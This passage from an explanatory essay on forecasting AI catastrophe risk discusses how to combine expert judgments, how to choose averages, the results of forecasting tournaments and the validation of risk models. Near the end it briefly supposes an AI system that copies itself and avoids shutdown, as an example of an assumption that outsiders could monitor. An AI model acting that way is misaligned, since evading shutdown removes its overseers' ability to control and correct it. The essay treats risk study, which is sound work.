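Where one expert is ignorant, the cell counts toward whatever the other's evidence supports. Adding up the cells gives 0.076 for catastrophe, 0.408 for no catastrophe, 0.490 for ignorance and 0.026 for conflict. There are two common ways to deal with the conflict. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the rest by 1 − 0.026, which yields [0.078, 0.419, 0.503]. Yager's rule adds it to the ignorance, which yields [0.076, 0.408, 0.516]. Both rules give a higher belief in catastrophe than either expert's own 4.5%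 or 6%, because they treat the experts as separate sources of evidence.

That assumption fails if the experts have read the same papers. Suppose ten researchers each hold the triplet [0.15, 0, 0.85] because of the same article. Either rule would raise their combined belief to 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, even though they have only one article's worth of evidence. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works more like an average, for experts who share their evidence. The combined triplet for A and B is then about [0.052, 0.248, 0.7].

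The result depends even more on what the analyst takes "15%" and "20%" to mean:

| How the analyst treats the other 85% and 80% | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| As ignorance | 32% | 100% |
| As evidence against, from experts who are 30% reliable (Dempster) | 7.8% | 58% |
| As evidence against, from fully reliable experts (Dempster) | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| As evidence against, from fully reliable experts (Yager) | 3% | 32% |

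The same two statements can therefore support a belief of 3% or 32%. Lohn proposes still asking experts for a probability, but also asking them separately how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. This would remove much of the guesswork with little extra effort.

Lohn acknowledges that the rules for combining expert judgments can give different results, and that some results are paradoxical. For example, suppose one expert is 99% certain that the next global disaster will be a war, another is 99% certain that it will be an asteroid, and both give 1% to a pandemic. Dempster's rule discards everything they disagree about, which makes a pandemic certain. He also notes that experts may judge belief and plausibility less accurately than probability, because they have had less practice. He describes all of these measures as attempts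 to "quantify the unknowable" and values his own mainly for clearer communication.

A belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7% are also hard to act on. A government that acted only on belief would do almost nothing, while one that acted only on plausibility would treat disaster as nearly certain. Plausibility is high for any danger that nobody has investigated, including many absurd ones. To weigh a costly measure against the risk, the government would still need a rule for choosing a number between the two, and it would then be using that number as a probability.

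### Which average to report

Surveys raise the problem of combination on a larger scale. Shendruk objects that combining baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. Even someone who trusts the individual answers has to choose an average, and the choice can change the headline by a factor of ten. Suppose five people give the following chances of extinction from AI:

0.001%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 60%

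The mean is 15.2%, the median is 5% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.5%. All three are correct summaries of the same answers, but they react differently when someone changes their mind:

| Change | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 5% | 1.5% |
| The lowest answer falls to one in a billion | 15.2% | 5% | 0.24% |
| The highest answer rises to 99% | 23.0% | 5% | 3.5% |
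| The two highest rise to 90% and 99% | 39.0% | 5% | 7.9% |

The most worried person contributes 12 of the 15.2 points in the original mean. The geometric mean gives similar influence to the most confident sceptic, because if that person answered zero, the result would be zero whatever the other four believed. The median ignores how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, which protects it from careless or provocative answers. But it also stays at 5% when two of the five people become almost certain of disaster.

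The right average depends on why the answers differ. A policymaker who thinks each of the five people is equally likely to be right should use the mean, for the same reason that it is the right summary of uncertainty within one person's model. Few policymakers would trust five strangers equally, and those who trust some more than others should give those people's answers more weight. The geometric mean has a good record on questions with known answers, but that is a weak reason to use it here. If one person answers one in a billion instead of one in 100,000, the group's figure falls from 1.5% to 0.24%, and nobody can reliably tell such small probabilities apart.

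If a rule required governments to act on any risk above 2%, the mean or median of these five people's estimates would trigger it, but the geometric mean would not. An organisation that could choose the type of average after seeing the estimates could therefore determine the policy. It should choose the average in advance and publish every individual estimate, so that readers can see that one of the five expects disaster and another practically rules it out.

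## Checking estimates of events that have not happened

People can decide which weather forecasters to trust by comparing their probabilities with how often it rains. If it rains on about 30 of the 100 days for which a forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain, her forecasts are good. Nobody can check forecasts of human extinction this way, because nobody will be left to check them if it happens, and until then the only recorded outcome will be that it has not happened yet.

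### How many trials a test needs

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a disaster at 1% and another puts it at 10%. Each time the disaster fails to happen, the evidence shifts towards the first forecaster by a factor of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. After *n* independent trials without a disaster, the total shift is

(0.99 / 0.90)ⁿ

which first passes 20 when *n* is 32. Smaller probabilities need more trials. It takes 332 to favour 0.1% over 1% by 20 to 1, and 113 to favour the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI in the 2022 tournament (0.38%) over the AI experts' (3%). Each of those 113 trials would have to be a separate world that develops AI between 2022 and 2100. If humanity is still here in 2100, that will favour the superforecasters by only 1.03 to 1.

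For catastrophes that leave survivors, one disaster is much more informative than one trial without a disaster. It would favour an estimate of 10% per trial over an estimate of 1% by 10 to 1. It would take about 24 trials without a disaster to favour the lower estimate as strongly.

Counting each year as a trial does not solve the problem, because the AI systems of 2050 will differ from those of 2026, so safe years now are weak evidence about later ones. A safe decade in the 2030s would not count against a forecast that puts most of the danger after 2050.

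### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A forecast can also change the outcome. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel in mid-2026 about a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, some panelists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. If people also take precautions in response to forecasts, an accurate warning can help prevent the catastrophe and then seem to have been wrong.

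Suppose 100 separate dangers each have a 10% chance of ending in disaster if nobody acts and a 1% chance if people take precautions. If a warning always leads to precautions, about one disaster will happen instead of ten. Someone who compares the warnings with the record will conclude that they exaggerated the risk tenfold, although every one of them was correct. A forecaster who said 1% because she expected people to heed the warnings will look far more accurate, but she was right only because others gave those warnings.

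Forecasters can avoid some of this confusion by giving one probability for a world that takes precautions and another for a world that does not, as the experts in the Delphi study did. Only one of those worlds will exist, however, so the other probability will remain untested. People whose warnings were wrong can therefore always say that the warning worked. To support that claim, they would need evidence that a specific precaution stopped something, for example that a safeguard blocked a real attempt to make a weapon.

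### The tournament's first 38 answers

Since nobody can test long-range forecasts, researchers test the forecasters on questions whose answers will be known sooner. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an early survey of AI researchers, suggested testing its respondents on the milestones they expected within ten years. It also cited a long-term study in which political experts predicted events less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did.

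The 2022 tournament provides the fullest test so far. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, on subjects that included AI, nuclear weapons, biological weapons and renewable energy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability that each gave to what happened:

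| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

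The four outcomes have a common cause. Language models improved faster than most people expected, and anyone who missed that would have done badly on all four. If the outcomes count as a single surprise, the experts' advantage over the superforecasters is only about 2.5 to 1, the ratio of their average probabilities. An analyst could multiply the probabilities in each column if the outcomes were independent. The advantage would then be about 65 to 1, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better.

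The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters on all of these questions, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Specialists may simply tend to expect a lot of progress in their own field.

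The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

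The institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen. On unlikely events, the usual scores hardly distinguish a careful forecaster from a careless one. If an event has a 1% chance, a forecaster who misses the risk and always says 0% has an average Brier score of 0.0100, while one who correctly says 1% has an average of 0.0099.

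### What follows for the risk estimates

The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, which supports a higher estimate of the danger than they gave. But their views on the speed of progress explain only part of the gap between them and the experts. Even on the assumption of AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction was 1% and the experts' was 6%. The groups also disagree about what would happen after AGI arrives, and none of the 38 questions tested that.

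The Forecasting Research Institute also looked for a link between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters did not give consistently higher or lower estimates than the others.

These results leave open whether short-term skill helps in judging long-term risk. Most participants were about equally accurate, which makes any link between accuracy and risk estimates hard to detect. Even with all 169 participants, chance alone could easily produce a correlation of 0.15 in either direction, so the test could have missed a weak link. For now, neither group can cite its record as evidence that its risk estimate is better. Someone who gave the two groups equal weight before these results has little reason to change that.

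More of the questions can be answered in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he has said so, and the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 if he has not.

### AI forecasts and what happened in 2026

Forecasters had also underestimated AI progress before the tournament. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best score on the MATH benchmark by June 2022. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they expected 12.7%, which was much too low, and that many considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely. In a second contest, for 2023, the forecasters' predictions were again too low, and experts' predictions were even lower. In the 2022 tournament,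 however, superforecasters were further off than experts, so neither group is always the better judge of AI progress.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has made similar mistakes. In August and September 2025, it estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved only one of these seven famous problems, each of which has a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The median estimate for a solution by 2030 was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The panel's own report, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), shows that the experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving at least 50% and another quarter 10% or less.

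AI solved two of the problems within 15 months. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. The agents needed 88 hours, and another AI model took 17 more to write the proof in a form that a computer could check, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. In late 2025, the median forecast on the forecasting website Metaculus had been that this problem would be solved in December 2059.

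The panel's question will nevertheless stay open for years. Under its terms, a problem is solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so, and the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. No solution from 2026 can qualify before late 2028. The process took seven years for the one earlier prize. Mathematicians may also be slow to accept the Riemann proof, because it consists of about 17 million lines of code with no paper to explain them, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

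These rules could give better scores to forecasters who judged AI's abilities less accurately. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, gave a solution by 2027 only a 2% chance because he had read the two-year rule. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median. If recognition again takes seven years, the answer for 2030 will be "no". The median forecast will then have a better Brier score than Mayland's (0.04 against 0.16), although his was closer to the truth about what AI could do.

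A forecast about regulation had a similar problem. A precise question is easy to score, but it can exclude events relevant to what people wanted to know. The panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the suspension because Anthropic had already released the models.

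In late 2025, the panel also forecast progress in a narrower ability, solving hard programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best score on one set of these problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The jump was less dramatic than it looks because, as one reader pointed out, the test had only 15 problems, and earlier models had between them already solved three of the five that GPT-5.2 solved.

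In spring 2026, the panel predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. METR measured a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

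People who expect fast progress have done better on such tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines what 421 people, most with some experience in AI, predicted for the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, above 10%.

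| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annual rate of revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

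The median forecast was close on most of the benchmarks, but far too low on revenue and far too high on public concern. The respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating from "medium" to "high" for the risk that its models would help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. The forecasters did worst on how AI affects the world, which estimates of catastrophe depend on. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest, so the results don't show which view of the future is right.

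### Testing the early steps

People who build risk models face the same problem as forecasters. Jackson and colleagues write that nobody can show a model is valid without comparing it with real outcomes, but the model's purpose is to help prevent those outcomes. Experts at the workshop on AI risk modelling discussed what would count as a good enough test. They did not resolve the problem, but they considered several partial tests, and researchers have tried some of them.

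The most common substitute is to forecast smaller events that might come before a catastrophe, as the tournament and the panel have both done. For example, the panel's experts gave a 62% chance of a smaller AI disaster by 2050. If one does happen, they see a 25% chance that it will come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. These figures imply an overall chance of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035, so the forecast can be tested within a decade.

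A forecaster can pass this test and still be badly wrong about catastrophe. Suppose two people both give a 30% chance to a serious AI accident by 2035. One thinks such an accident would have a 10% chance of growing into a global catastrophe, and the other thinks 0.1%. Their estimates of the catastrophe are 3% and 0.03%, but they will get the same score for their accident forecasts.

Trials in which people attempt a task with and without AI can test single steps of a risk model more directly. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the results with the model's estimate before adding them to the model. Companies and outside testers already run such trials, but workshop participants thought that using them to check risk models was largely unexplored. Epoch AI mentions one such comparison, in which superforecasters and biology experts had drastically underestimated how much AI would help.

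Small trials leave a lot of uncertainty. If 5 of 50 novices succeed without AI and 15 of 50 succeed with it, the measured uplift is 20 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 35. The trial would show that AI helps, but not whether a model that assumed an uplift of 10 points was wrong.

### Comparing predicted losses with recorded ones

For harms that happen every year, analysts can compare a model's predictions with reported losses. Murray and colleagues give this as a reason to use numbers. If a model predicts ten times the usual damage and the yearly figures hardly change, its builders know they have to review it, whereas a prediction of "significant" damage is hard to prove wrong. Murray and colleagues admit there is still little data on losses caused by AI.

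Cybercrime offers the best opportunity to check such estimates. Americans reported to the FBI that they lost nearly $21 billion to it in 2025. For 2026, the expert panel's median forecast is $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. But reported losses grew by about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025, and if that continues, the figure for 2026 will be about $27 billion. A result close to $27 billion would not show which of the panel's scenarios was nearer the truth, or that AI had made any difference.

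The workshop's participants also said that different sources give very different figures for the same damage, and that records of attacks seldom show whether the attacker used AI. Comparisons with a world without AI are getting harder too, because criminals increasingly use AI in ways that investigators cannot see. Trials with recruited participants may soon be the only way to measure how much difference AI makes.

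Yearly records are even less useful for rare disasters, because the recorded loss is zero in almost every year. A long run without disasters can still rule out the highest estimates. Murray and colleagues argue that the absence of recent biological attacks sets an upper limit on the risk from biological weapons. The limit is loose, because ten years without an attack rule out, with 95% confidence, only yearly probabilities above about 26%.

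### Several models of the same scenario

Another test, which the workshop favoured, is to have separate teams model the same scenario and compare their answers. Disagreement is also useful, because the teams can look for the assumption that caused it.

Weather and climate researchers go further and combine their models by Bayesian model averaging. The combined probability of an event X is

P(X) = w₁P₁(X) + w₂P₂(X) + …

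where each model's weight *w* depends on how well it has predicted past outcomes. A weather model faces a new test every day, so the weights soon reflect real skill. For AI catastrophe they would hardly move. Suppose that one model gives a yearly risk of 1%, another gives 10%, and both start with a weight of one half, which makes the combined risk 5.5%. After a year without a catastrophe, the weights are 52% and 48%, and the combined risk is 5.3%. For a long time, the result would depend almost entirely on the weights that somebody chose at the start.

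Researchers have hardly begun to use this method for AI. SaferAI's models and the rival Berkeley proposal have no scenario in common, so they can't be compared on one. When SaferAI compared human experts with AI estimators, it tested the inputs to one model but not its structure. Jackson and colleagues add that even if several groups modeled the same scenario, differences in structure would make their results hard to compare.

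### Sensitivity analysis

A team can also test a model without any outside data, by changing one input at a time to see how much the answer moves. Suppose that a model assumes ten attempted attacks a year, a 2% chance that each succeeds, and a 5% chance that a successful attack spreads widely. The expected number of large attacks is

10 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.01

or one in a hundred years. If the chance of success could be anything from 0.5% to 8%, the answer ranges from 0.0025 to 0.04, a factor of 16. If the chance of spreading is between 4% and 6%, the answer changes by a factor of only 1.5. The team should therefore spend its time on the chance of success.

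Changing one input at a time can understate the uncertainty, because inputs often change together. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. If three inputs double together, the estimate is eight times as high, although each alone would only have doubled it. Most current models treat their inputs as independent. A model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be connected, and one with ten inputs has 45, which workshop participants saw as a strong argument for keeping models small.

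The workshop also discussed Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among its causes. Suppose AI raises the number of attempted attacks from 100 to 200 and the chance of success from 2% to 6%, so successful attacks rise from 2 to 12. If the number of attempts rises first, that adds 2 successes, and the higher chance then adds 8. If the chance rises first, that adds 4, and the extra attempts then add 6. The Shapley value is each factor's average contribution over the two orders, which is 4 of the 10 extra successes for the extra attempts and 6 for the higher chance.

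A model is at least consistent if it ranks the causes in the same order of importance when different groups of experts supply the inputs. It could still be wrong, because varying the inputs will not reveal a route to disaster that the team left out. SaferAI compared the contributions of its four quantities in the cyber study, but the workshop still listed the choice of quality measures for AI risk models as a subject for research.

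### Keeping track of assumptions

The workshop found that noticing when a risk model has become wrong is more manageable than proving it right. Every risk model rests on assumptions, such as how often attackers try something, how much skill each step takes and how well defences work. Jackson and colleagues propose recording each assumption with its evidence and the team's confidence in it, then checking it against new incident reports, intelligence on attackers and logs of how people use AI systems. The experts did not agree on how often teams should update their models, but they generally thought that a fixed schedule would not be enough and that events such as a much more capable AI system or a new type of attack should prompt an update.

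The assumptions behind a risk estimate can quickly go out of date. In its cyber study, SaferAI based its estimates of present risk on the best AI available in October 2025, which solved 55% of the tasks on Cybench. By the end of that year, the best score was 82%, according to Epoch AI. The test conditions may have differed, but a 27-point difference in about two months is a good reason to revisit the estimates. Anyone could notice the change because SaferAI had published the score its estimates depended on.

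Few estimates of catastrophe allow this kind of check. Someone who says only that the risk is 10% gives outsiders nothing to monitor. If she adds that the figure assumes no AI system can yet copy itself and avoid shutdown, they will know to ask for a new estimate once a system can. Outsiders can check a company's assumptions only if they have the relevant information, and much of it belongs to the company, such as logs of how people use its models. The workshop's participants suggested legal protection for people who disclose risks in good faith, and having different organisations build models and audit them. They also worried that the field has too little money and staff to keep its models up to date.
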